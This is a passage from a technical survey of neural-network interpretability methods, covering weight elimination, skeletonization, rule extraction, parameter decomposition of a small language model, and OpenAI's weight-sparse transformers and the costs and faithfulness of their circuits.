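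The sunspot network started with eight hidden units. During the first 5,000 sweeps, the penalty removed the output weights of five of them, whose input weights then decayed as well. Each of the remaining three depends mainly on a single past year, either one, two or nine years before the predicted year. But 34 of their 36 input weights are still nonzero, so a reader can identify the main influences but cannot state exactly what the network computes.

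Weigend and colleagues stopped training at 3,900 or about 5,800 sweeps with weight elimination, and at 1,000 or about 2,100 without it. They had to stop early without the penalty because longer training led to overfitting, but could wait for the network to settle with it, so these figures don't measure a slowdown. The longer run would have taken about an hour on their workstation, and the two methods gave predictions of similar quality.

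#### Skeletonization

Mozer and Smolensky removed whole units instead of adding a penalty, because they had found it difficult to balance a second error term against the first. Training often got stuck in compromises that only partly satisfied either term. SLUG's length penalty is also a second error term, so some of its failed runs may have got stuck like this.

Skeletonization starts by training a network that is larger than necessary. It then estimates how much the error would rise without each unit, removes the unit that matters least and trains the network again. Testing every removal separately would be slow, so the program treats each unit's activity as if it were multiplied by a factor, equal to 1 when the unit is present and 0 when it is absent. Back-propagation gives the rate at which the error changes with this factor, and the program uses that rate as its estimate.

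Mozer and Smolensky list improving generalisation, speeding up learning and understanding a network through "rules" as separate uses of the method. For understanding, they say, one might prefer a simple network that is right 95 per cent of the time to a complex one that is always right. In one example, a network's output should be on if inputs A and B are both on, or if all four inputs are off. One hidden unit handles the rule about A and B, and another handles the exception. The units' average relevance scores are 1.49 and 0.17 respectively, so the program would remove the exception unit first. The remaining network would follow the rule about A and B, which is correct in 15 of the 16 cases.

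In another example, a network had to tell two groups of toy trains apart using seven features, although two were enough. After ordinary training, the network used nearly all seven, because most were partly correlated with the answer. Skeletonization reduced them to a sufficient pair in each of 100 runs. Removing inputs at random would succeed in fewer than 10 per cent of runs.

Mozer and Smolensky also claim that networks with few hidden units learn more slowly. They tested this on a task in which two inputs determine which of four other inputs the output has to copy. Networks with four hidden units took a median of 52 sweeps, and 17 per cent had not succeeded after 1,000. Networks with eight hidden units took a median of 25 sweeps and never failed. Trimming the eight-unit networks to four units and retraining them brought the total to 45 sweeps, and all of them could still do the task.

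The size of a network can therefore affect training separately from any restriction on its weights. In the four-room world, constrained SLUG also succeeded far more often with 16 units than with eight. It may be easier to get a small, readable network by training a large one and trimming it than by training a small one from the start.

The advantage was less consistent on a task with random inputs and outputs. Networks trimmed from six hidden units to two failed in 8.3 per cent of runs, compared with 17 per cent for networks that began with two, and both needed about the same amount of training. On one of the ten training sets, though, the trimmed networks failed more often. Mozer and Smolensky do not show the weights from either task, so we can compare how quickly and reliably the small networks trained but cannot judge how readable they were.

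### The reported costs

| Method | Restriction | What the reader gains | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Every weight shrinks by 0.2 per cent after each update | Sizes that indicate usefulness, and some units with clear meanings | Slower learning in Melz's comparison; Hinton's own training times are probably wrong |
| Melz's tied weights | Equal weights for corresponding people, and fixed weights for one unit | One unit with a known meaning | Slower learning than with free weights, but faster than with decay |
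| GDS | A penalty that favours weights of −6, 0 and 6 | A short list of IF-THEN rules | No loss of accuracy on DNA, about 5 percentage points on interest rates; training time not reported |
| RuleNet | Extracted rules go back into the network during training | Explicit condition-action rules | A gain instead of a cost: better learning and generalisation than other neural networks |
| Weight elimination | A penalty that roughly counts the large weights | Three hidden units instead of eight | No clear loss of accuracy; effect on training speed not reported |
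| Skeletonization | The program removes the least relevant units | Fewer units or inputs, and sometimes a simple rule | Exceptions to the rule may be lost; no extra training on the copying task |

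## Can a readable form be recovered after free training?

Constrained SLUG had to learn to predict and become readable at the same time. A researcher could separate the two tasks by training the network freely, which takes about 300 steps in the three-room world, and then converting its weights. If the freely trained weights are a mixed version W′ = QWQ\* of readable matrices W, undoing the change of basis would recover W, but finding Q is difficult.

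### Learning Q during training

Mozer and Bachrach tried to learn Q and W together. The network predicts with W′, which the program stores as the product of Q, W and Q\*. Only W has to satisfy the update graph's constraints. Back-propagation finds how the error changes with each entry of W′, and the program then computes the corresponding changes to Q and W.

The product contains both Q and its inverse, which complicates the calculation because each entry of an inverse generally depends on every entry of the original matrix. If a 2 × 2 matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), for instance, every entry of its inverse is divided by ad − bc, so changing a affects all four. Mozer and Bachrach avoided this by requiring Q to be orthogonal. The inverse of an orthogonal matrix is the same matrix with its rows and columns exchanged, so each entry of Q\* is an entry of Q.

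This shortcut left Q with only 10 degrees of freedom instead of 30. The output unit's row has to be (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), so orthogonality forces the rest of the first column to be 0, and Q can mix only the five hidden units with one another.

Learning Q only partly offset the harm from the constraints, and Mozer and Bachrach give no step counts or success rates to show how much it helped. They print one solution for the three-room world. Its W′ doesn't look like an update graph, but it can be decomposed into Q and a W that is an update graph.

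The program still had to find an update graph while the network was learning, so this experiment didn't test conversion after free training. Mozer and Bachrach mention decomposing the finished weights as an alternative, but had not tried it.

### Using tests as coordinates

The finished weights of the three-unit solutions are easy to decompose if they are exact. Mozer and Bachrach don't describe the method below, but it follows from Rivest and Schapire's idea that each node stands for the result of a test.

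In the rotated three-unit network from earlier, hidden units A and B each mix two lights. The output unit's row in the matrix for moving up is (0, 0.6, −0.8), so the network predicts the result of the test "U?" as 0.6 × A − 0.8 × B, which must be the value of UP. The output row for moving down is (0, 0.8, 0.6), so DOWN is 0.8 × A + 0.6 × B. Together with (1, 0, 0) for the current light, these rows form the matrix Q\* that undoes the rotation. Rewriting the network in terms of the three test results restores the readable weights without further training.

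Other tests would work too, as long as they measure three different lights. Every test in this world gives the value of a light or its opposite, so each row would still have a single entry of 1 or −1. The same method should remove the surplus units from a six-unit network, because three test results are enough to predict all the others. If the weights were only nearly exact, the recovered entries would be close to these values, and longer tests would be less accurate.

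In 2001, Littman and Sutton, with Satinder Singh, made tests the basis of a general model called a predictive state representation. Its state is a list of predictions for a chosen set of tests, from which it can calculate the prediction for any other test. Each number in the state therefore has a meaning that someone can check by running the test. They contrast this with models whose hidden states all start out interchangeable, which they say creates many places for training to get stuck. SLUG's hidden units are interchangeable in the same way.

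A linear predictive representation never needs more tests than the smallest equivalent hidden-state model has states. The proof constructs the tests by a search that lengthens them by one action and observation at a time, keeping a new test only if its results are not a weighted sum of the results of those already chosen.

One of their examples has five positions in a row. The action "float" moves the system one position left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the right-hand end. The observation is 1 if the system was already at that end when it reset, and 0 otherwise. The search chooses five tests, each of which asks for the probability of seeing only 0s:

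- float
- reset
- float, reset
- float, float, reset
- float, float, float, reset

After a float, the new prediction for "reset" is the old prediction for "float, reset", so the model just copies it, as an update graph would. Only the last test requires mixing. Its new prediction is

0.25 × p(float) − 0.0625 × p(reset) + 0.75 × p(float, float, reset)

where p is the old prediction for each test. (The published formula attaches the first two weights to different tests, but that version doesn't reproduce the probabilities given elsewhere in the paper, and this one does.) A person can say what every number in the state means, even though one row of weights blends three of them.

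Littman and Sutton say that Rivest and Schapire strongly influenced them. They take the term "test" from the 1994 paper and say its representation is extremely compact for some environments. But they say it treated only the deterministic case, which they call significantly different. Littman and Sutton do not cite SLUG, so the two linear generalisations of the update graph seem to have developed separately.

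This difference affects the size of the model. Rivest and Schapire's tests read the sensor once, at the end, whereas a predictive representation also has to give the probability of a whole sequence of observations. If each of two lights is on with probability one half, we still can't work out how likely they are to be on together. In the three-room world, a linear predictive representation would therefore need eight tests, one for each distinguishable state, while three are enough for SLUG's single readings. Littman and Sutton also leave how to learn these representations to later work.

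### Grouping weights into rules

Tests can recover SLUG's readable form because its units are linear. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991), Towell and Shavlik extracted rules from trained networks with nonlinear units. Their method looks for rules of the form "if at least N of these M conditions are true" and begins by grouping a unit's incoming weights by size.

In their illustration, a unit has three weights close to 6.1 and four close to 1.1, and it turns on if its total exceeds 10.9. The program replaces each weight with its group's average. Any two large weights add up to 12.2, which is enough to turn the unit on, but one large weight and all four small ones total only 10.5. The small weights therefore never make a difference, so the program removes them and rewrites the unit as "if 2 of {A, C, F}". In less clear cases, it uses the training examples to check which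 groups are needed. It also retrains the biases, with the weights held fixed, so that the units work properly as on-or-off rules.

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two DNA tasks, finding promoters (the sites where the reading of a gene begins) and finding the boundaries between exons and introns. The extracted rules were about as accurate on new examples as the networks they came from. In earlier tests the rules had been more accurate, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after changes to training reduced the networks' overfitting. For promoters, the rules replaced a network of about 3,000 links with a table that they call "somewhat murky" but far easier to understand.

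This success depended heavily on the networks' starting point. Towell and Shavlik first translated a set of biologists' rules into a network, with large weights for the conditions in each rule and small ones for other possible connections. The initial network gave the same answers as the rules, which correctly classified only 50 per cent of the promoter examples and 61 per cent of the boundary examples. They then refined the network by training it, using weight decay to make the result easier to interpret.

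Starting from rules gave each hidden unit a name, and the units largely kept their meanings during training. They also stayed close to fully on or fully off, as the extraction method requires. Towell and Shavlik say that randomly configured networks violate these assumptions, so the method was limited to networks built from rules. The method would not work on the rotated version of SLUG, for example, where unit A can be −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 or 1.4 and can't be described by a rule about a single light.

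### Clustering the states

Hidden activities can vary continuously even when the task has only a few distinct states. Das and Mozer (1993) addressed this problem with DOLCE, a network that groups its hidden activity patterns into clusters during training. DOLCE treats each pattern as a noisy version of one of the true states and moves it towards the centres of the clusters it most likely came from.

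The program makes this correction weakly at first and more strongly as the prediction error falls. Suppose a single hidden unit has an activity of 0.8, and two equally common clusters have centres at 0 and 1. If the assumed noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the corrected activity is about 0.77, because both clusters are still plausible. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the corrected activity is about 0.999. Because the correction strengthens gradually, back-propagation can work throughout training, which would not be possible if the program rounded the activities from the start. The program begins with more clusters than it should need, and an added penalty tends to eliminate the unnecessary ones.

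Das and Mozer compared DOLCE with other methods on seven small artificial languages, training ten networks per language and testing each on 3,000 new strings. DOLCE made fewer errors than all the alternatives, including one that trained an ordinary network and clustered its activities afterwards. Das and Mozer argue that clustering afterwards can fail because ordinary training does not push the network to keep the activity patterns for different states apart.

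The comparison doesn't show how clustering during training affects its speed. Das and Mozer report no training times, and they restarted or replaced the runs that did not learn their training examples. They measured accuracy on new strings, not how well a person could read the result. DOLCE's clusters also make the activities, not the weights, easier to interpret. In the three-room world, the clusters would ideally correspond to the automaton's eight distinguishable states, so the reader would not get the more compact description in terms of three lights.

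Sebastian Thrun, who also worked on extracting rules from networks, objected that methods requiring special training or a special architecture don't apply to arbitrary networks. His objection applies to both of these methods. One needs a network built from rules and the other changes how the network learns, so neither could help someone who already has a trained network and wants to know what it computes.

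### Splitting trained weights into parts

Parameter decomposition avoids Thrun's objection by leaving the original network unchanged. It looks for simpler sets of weights that add up to the trained ones, with only a few sets needed for any particular input.

The rotated SLUG network shows what such parts could look like. Its matrix for moving up has eight nonzero entries, but it is the sum of three simple matrices. Each one reads a single mixture of the old activities and writes it to the new activities in fixed proportions:

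| Link in the readable network | What the part reads | Where it writes the value |
|---|---|---|
| UP to CUR | 0.6 × A − 0.8 × B | 1 × to the output unit |
| DOWN to UP | 0.8 × A + 0.6 × B | 0.6 × to A, −0.8 × to B |
| CUR to DOWN | the output unit | 0.8 × to A, 0.6 × to B |

A matrix of this kind has rank one. The three parts correspond to the three links that the rotation had hidden, but the whole matrix can be split into three rank-one parts in infinitely many other ways. Requiring that only a few parts be needed at a time helps to choose between these splits. If the robot moves up twice and only the final reading matters, the first move needs only the link from DOWN to UP and the second only the link from UP to CUR. Other splits would usually need more parts. This example is only an illustration, and the papers below test the method on other networks.

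#### From toy models to a language model

Braun and colleagues introduced the first method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). APD trains a set of parts to add up to the original network and uses only the most important ones on each example (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025). It estimates each part's importance from how the output would respond to small changes in that part.

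*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes why APD was impractical. Every part is as large as the original network, so 100 parts take up 100 times the memory. The user must also choose how many parts to use per example, and the right number is usually unknown in advance. Even on toy models, APD found the right parts only within a very narrow range of settings.

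Their own method, SPD, saves memory by using rank-one parts, each of which needs 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824 for a 768-by-768 matrix. A second, smaller set of networks estimates how important each part is for the current input, from 0 to 1. The program then multiplies each part by a random number between its importance and 1, and trains the parts so that the output still matches the original network's. A part can therefore shrink by any amount if its importance is 0, but not at all if it is 1. A penalty keeps the importances low.

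The random multipliers guard against parts that cancel each other out. If two duplicate units in SLUG fed the output through weights of 3 and −3, removing both links would change nothing, but removing one would ruin the prediction. A method that only removed both together could wrongly treat them as unimportant.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. SPD recovered the mechanisms in every case, including in two models where APD had failed. Because they knew the mechanisms, they could also tell which rank-one parts belonged together, which is harder in an unfamiliar network.

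*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by several of the same researchers, applies a stronger version of the method, called VPD, to a small language model with 67 million parameters. The model is a transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. VPD also searches for the combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal does the most damage, and trains the decomposition to withstand their removal.

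#### What the decomposition recovered

VPD split 24 of the model's weight matrices into about 10,000 active rank-one parts. The model needs an average of 205 of them for each token. Many have a recognisable role. One responds to the word "it", for example, and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". In a separate test, the number of active parts stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 while the number available varied eightfold. This is evidence that the method doesn't add more specialised parts just because more are available.

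Some of the parts reveal structure that is hard to see in the model's own layout. A transformer uses attention to bring in information from earlier tokens, and each attention layer has several heads that do this in parallel. Researchers usually study one head at a time, but in the second layer VPD found a pair of parts that direct attention to recent tokens across several heads. Removing the interaction between the two parts largely eliminated that attention in all the heads that had it. This function is spread over several of the network's units, as UP is in the rotated SLUG network.

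#### What it cost

Keeping only the parts that VPD considers important makes the language model less accurate. The researchers measure this by the loss on new text, which is lower when the predictions are better. They also work out how early in its original training the model had reached the same loss:

| Parts used | Loss | Equivalent share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
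| All the parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping every part with an importance above 0, and no others, gives a model about as good as the original was after 12 per cent of its training. A reader who studies only those parts is therefore studying a noticeably worse model.

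The parts labelled unimportant can also matter in combination. A 20-step search for harmful combinations changed the model's predictions moderately, by 0.83 on a standard measure of difference (the KL divergence). With 320 steps the difference was 40.2, and the predictions no longer resembled the original's. The researchers would like the decomposition to be more robust, but they don't think it should withstand every combination, because a long enough search can add up many tiny, unrelated effects that would hardly ever occur together in practice.

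The method also needs a separate network to estimate importance. The published dimensions imply that this network has about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the language model. It adds computation after the original training, whereas SLUG's constraints slow the original training itself.

Even with the parts identified, a person can't yet state everything the model computes. The researchers draw diagrams of which parts influence one another on particular inputs, but they point out that the diagrams don't specify how to calculate one part's activity from another's. A reader can work out SLUG's predictions by hand from its update graph, but can't do the same for this model from the diagrams alone.

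The researchers also tested whether they understood one part of the model well enough to change it by hand. The part helps to complete emoticons, and they edited it so that the model would favour the letter "o" after the opening colon. The edit worked, but it also affected other predictions. They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small adjustment to the weights. With 947 training examples, LoRA caused fewer side effects than the manual edit, both in the surrounding text and elsewhere. With only 10 examples, it did better in the surrounding text but worse elsewhere. The researchers call the example "cherry picked" because they chose a task that seemed to depend on only a few parts.

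## Does the trade-off persist in transformers with sparse weights?

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers to predict Python code. They restricted the weights during training, whereas parameter decomposition starts from a transformer already trained without such restrictions. Mozer and Bachrach had also restricted weights during training, though Gao and colleagues don't cite SLUG.

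A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each entry in the list is called a channel. The layers read from these lists and add to them, and the model predicts the next token from the final list. Some layers use attention to copy information from earlier tokens, and others consist of ordinary hidden units that work on one token at a time. In a normal, "dense" transformer, every hidden unit connects to every channel. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the sparse alternative as a network with many more units, each with only a few dozen connections.

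### Keeping only the largest weights

After each weight update, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix, whatever their sign, and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all of them at first, then steadily fewer over the first half of training, or the first 80 per cent for the largest and sparsest models. By the end, the sparsest models have about one nonzero weight in 1,000.

The constraint also covers the biases and the weights that encode the tokens. Gao and colleagues exempt one table, which adds a score for every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. The table is dense, but a reader already knows what each entry means, and it removes the need to store common pairs in the sparse weights.

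Keeping the k largest weights in a matrix, by magnitude, and setting the rest to zero is a projection onto the matrices with at most k nonzero weights. Setting a weight to zero adds its square to the squared distance from the original matrix, so dropping the smallest weights gives the nearest permitted matrix. With k = 2, the weights (0.7, 0.4, −0.1, 0.05) become (0.7, 0.4, 0, 0), at a squared distance of 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.0125. Dropping 0.4 instead of −0.1 would raise this to 0.1625. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls the same operation a "hard-thresholding projection". Gao and colleagues make an exception for weights whose removal would leave a hidden unit or an attention channel with fewer than four nonzero weights, so their result is not always the nearest matrix.

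This constraint is much looser than SLUG's because it limits the number of nonzero weights but not their values, so a weight can be negative and a unit can mix several inputs. It can still undo small corrections, as the strictest version of SLUG's projection would have done every time. A weight at zero stays there unless a single update makes it larger than the smallest weight the program keeps. Lowering the limit gradually should help, because small corrections can build up while most weights are still allowed to be nonzero.

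Gao and colleagues also tried a penalty based on a smoothed count of the nonzero weights. On a small language task, models trained with the penalty predicted slightly worse than models trained with the projection at every level of sparsity. When the penalty was strong, training often switched off all the weights, so the researchers had to stop the penalty from pushing the count below a fixed minimum.

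### Counting the connections that a task needs

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. A program then searches for the smallest part of the model that can still do the task. It removes hidden units, channels and other nodes by freezing them at their average activity, and learns which to keep by reducing the task error and the number of nodes together. The target is a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent.

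The part of the model that remains after pruning for a task is called a circuit. Readability is measured by the number of nonzero weights in the circuit, averaged over the tasks. When a sparse and a dense model had the same loss on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Freezing the nodes in a circuit badly damaged performance on its task, even with the rest of the model left intact.

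However, counting weights favours sparse models. Two circuits with the same number of nodes will get different scores if one has fewer weights between its nodes. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that circuits in vision transformers pruned after dense training had far fewer weights than the original model's circuits but just as many nodes.

Models that are sparse during training may be different. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) repeated the OpenAI experiment on simple stories, but measured circuit size in nodes rather than weights. On two of his three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Sparse models therefore keep some advantage when nodes are counted, but the factor of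 16 may overstate how much less there is to understand.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights instead of circuits. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for recognising such places. One weight, for example, mattered around words like "called" and "shouted". To pass, a rule had to account for at least three quarters of the weight's effect, while the places it excluded accounted for no more than a quarter. They checked each rule on ten new samples of text:

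| Model | Weights set to zero | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, Python code | about 99% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | about 98% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | none | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | none | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and a training text. By this test, a nonzero weight is about six times as likely to be readable in the sparse model. But most of the sparse model's nonzero weights still fail the test, and a rule for when a weight matters doesn't describe what it contributes.

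### How one model closes a string

The clearest circuit in the OpenAI study determines how the model closes a string in Python. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections and works in two steps.

In the first layer of hidden units, one unit is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark, so it detects quotes. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.

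The second step is an attention head in a later layer. In attention, each earlier token has a key and a value, and the current token has a query. The product of query and key sets how much of each value the head copies. Here the key is the quote detector, the value is the quote type, and the query is a nearly constant positive number. The head therefore finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. A positive result favours a double mark, and a negative result favours a single mark.

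A made-up example shows why the words in between have little effect on the head's output. The product of query and key is 5 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at nine other tokens. Each token's share of attention is proportional to e raised to this product, which is about 148 for the mark and 1 for each of the others. The mark therefore gets 148/157 of the attention, or about 94 per cent. If it is a single quotation mark with a value of −1, and the other values are near 0, the head writes about −0.94.

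A person can read this circuit much like SLUG's diagrams, by starting at the output and following the links back. The two hidden units and the attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

One harder task is to count how deeply a list is nested, so that the model can close it with one bracket or two. The six main channels in the circuit for this task have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the parts left out of the researchers' description have another 1,217. The researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand.

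Reading the bracket circuit let the researchers predict a mistake. The circuit estimates depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The complete model did fail on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. Mozer and Bachrach's readers could also work out facts from the weights, but here the researchers found a fault they had not been looking for.

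### What the sparse models cost

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as dense models of comparable capability. They give several causes but don't say how much each contributes.

Two of the causes concern learning. Many hidden units die, meaning they stop taking part in the computation, which wastes the space they occupy. The rule that keeps at least four weights per unit reduces this but makes the predictions slightly worse. Gao and colleagues also believe their procedure is inefficient at exploring which weights to keep.

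The hardware also slows training, because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. A program can treat the zeros as ordinary numbers, but if one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, it does 1,000 multiplications for each useful one. Or it can skip the zeros and use the processor's general-purpose circuits. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these perform about 60 trillion operations a second, compared with about 989 trillion for the circuits that multiply blocks. Gao and colleagues found that skipping zeros was faster only when fewer than about 1 per cent of the weights were nonzero.

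Training also involves work that sparse weights don't remove. To decide which zero weights to bring back, the program calculates how the error depends on every weight, including the zeros. It also keeps running averages of these rates for every weight, and discarding most of the averages made learning worse. The early part of training is almost dense. Better programs could avoid some of this work, and Drori's version already trained about three times faster in his tests. But Gao and colleagues argue that even special hardware could not make scattered weights as efficient as dense ones, because it would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place.

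Sparse training can take less computation than dense training. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) studies language models that have to reuse limited text. At the best sparsity for a given amount of computation, sparse models matched the accuracy of dense ones with about 8 to 10 times fewer training operations. The sparsity in that study was chosen for efficiency, whereas Gao and colleagues made their models much sparser than efficiency would justify in order to get small circuits.

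### Why sparse training gets stuck

An earlier study, *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks* (Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2019), helps to explain why it is hard to choose which weights to keep. The researchers trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, in two ways. In the first, the network started dense and gradually lost its smallest weights. With 80 per cent of its weights gone, it was almost as accurate as the dense network. In the second, they fixed the final pattern of zeros from the first and trained only the remaining weights from the beginning. These networks ended up less accurate, even though the first method had found a better set of weights with the same zeros.

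Evci and colleagues then measured the error along paths between different sets of weights. The error falls all the way along a straight line from the sparse starting weights to the good solution, but training does not follow that line. A straight line from the worse solution to the good one crosses a barrier of high error. They could not find a curved path that avoided the barrier while the zero weights stayed fixed, though their search does not prove that none exists. When they let the zero weights change along the path, they consistently found one on which the error stayed much lower. There would be a similar barrier in SLUG if its projection allowed only one nonzero weight in each row.

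The OpenAI method restricts training less, because the network starts dense and the positions of the zeros can change throughout. Gao and colleagues report that lowering the limit on nonzero weights slowly helps substantially, but some schedules that cut most of the weights in the first few steps reached a similar final loss. A long dense phase may therefore be unnecessary if the choice of nonzero weights can still change later.

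### Is this the same trade-off as SLUG's?

Extra width helps both constrained SLUG and sparse transformers, though perhaps for different reasons. Spare units made constrained SLUG far more reliable in the four-room world, possibly because it could work without the faulty ones. Gao and colleagues found that a wider transformer with the same number of nonzero weights made better predictions and had smaller circuits. They point out that the wider model has more places to put those weights and fewer of them per unit.

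According to the superposition hypothesis, dense models save space by using the same units for several concepts. A limit on connections discourages this, so a sparse model needs more units to represent the same concepts. This may be a closer parallel to SLUG, whose constraints ruled out complementation links. The three-room world then needed six units instead of three.

SLUG's factor of 20 and the sparse transformers' factor of 100 to 1,000 measure different things, so the larger factor doesn't mean that the trade-off has worsened since SLUG. SLUG's factor compares the number of training steps needed to reach perfect predictions, which it could make with or without the constraints. A sparse transformer predicts worse than a dense one of the same size, and its factor is the extra computation it needs to match the dense one. A processor designed for scattered weights would run the transformers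 more efficiently but would not change SLUG's 6,000 steps.

In a successful SLUG run, longer training brought the weights closer to exact 0s and 1s. Training the sparse transformers on more text, by contrast, improved their predictions but generally made their circuits larger.

### Do the circuits show what the model does?

The strongest criticism of the OpenAI results is that the search for circuits can create much of a solution by choosing which nodes to remove. Drori tested the search on a nonsense task, in which the model had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, where the text called for "he" or "she". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95 per cent accuracy. The real task of choosing the pronoun needed about 10. The model had no reason to have learned the nonsense task, so much of the solution must have come from the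 search.

Drori found similar problems with sensible tasks. In one, the model reads a sentence with two names and has to pick the pronoun that matches the first. He searched for circuits using only sentences in which the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the 77 successful searches found this shortcut, which fails completely when both names have the same gender. The complete model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent in those cases, so it can't have relied on the shortcut.

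Drori removed nodes by setting their activity to zero instead of to its average. This gave smaller circuits, but he now thinks that averages might have given more faithful ones. He blames the search, not sparse training, for the faithfulness problem. His results don't show that the string circuit is wrong, and Gao and colleagues had checked that circuit by changing individual activities by hand. They also acknowledge that their circuits don't meet the strictest tests of faithfulness. SLUG avoids this problem because a reader can follow all of its weights without first cutting out a part.

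### From sparse models to dense ones

Because sparse models need so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They trained a new sparse model with "bridges", which translate the activities of each model into those of the other before every layer. During training, some predictions start in one model and finish in the other, and the sparse model learns to make these match the dense model's own predictions.

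Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by changing one channel in a sparse model and translating the change into the dense model. In the string task, they altered the channel for quote type so that a double quote looked like a single one. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used four-layer models, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. Using a bridge still requires training the sparse model, so it doesn't avoid the slower training.

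It is also hard to show that a sparse and a dense model work in the same way. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers of about 416 million weights to write steps of formal proofs, with up to 90 per cent of the weights at zero. They compared circuits from a dense model and one with 75 per cent zeros. The circuits shared few groups of connections, sometimes barely more than expected by chance. They seemed to share many attention heads when a fixed rule chose between heads with equal scores, but the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke those ties at random.

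Yan and colleagues reduce the training needed by working directly on the dense weights, replacing each weight matrix with the product of two sparse ones. This creates a set of intermediate units, each of which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. They did this for all 48 attention and hidden-layer matrices in GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI language model, and then retrained the nonzero weights while keeping the zeros fixed. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model they had trained with sparse weights from the start. Their method used 20.6 million tokens, about 140 times fewer than the 2.88 billion used for the other model.

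That figure excludes the original training of GPT-2, which a researcher studying an existing model doesn't have to repeat. The comparison also used mild sparsity, with about 68 per cent of the weights at zero, so it doesn't show that the method could match the OpenAI models with one nonzero weight in 1,000. On two of four tasks, the two approaches produced circuits of similar size for the same performance. On the other two, removing the sparse-trained model's circuits did almost no harm, so the search had not found the parts that mattered. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, but replaced only one of its matrices.

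Gao and colleagues have not scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable. They consider it infeasible to train a readable model at the frontier of capability, or to explain a whole frontier model with their method. They would like to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, in the hope that larger models reuse the same kinds of circuit. Another possibility is to train a bridged sparse model on a narrow set of important cases, such as deception. They also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case sparse weights would not make them readable.
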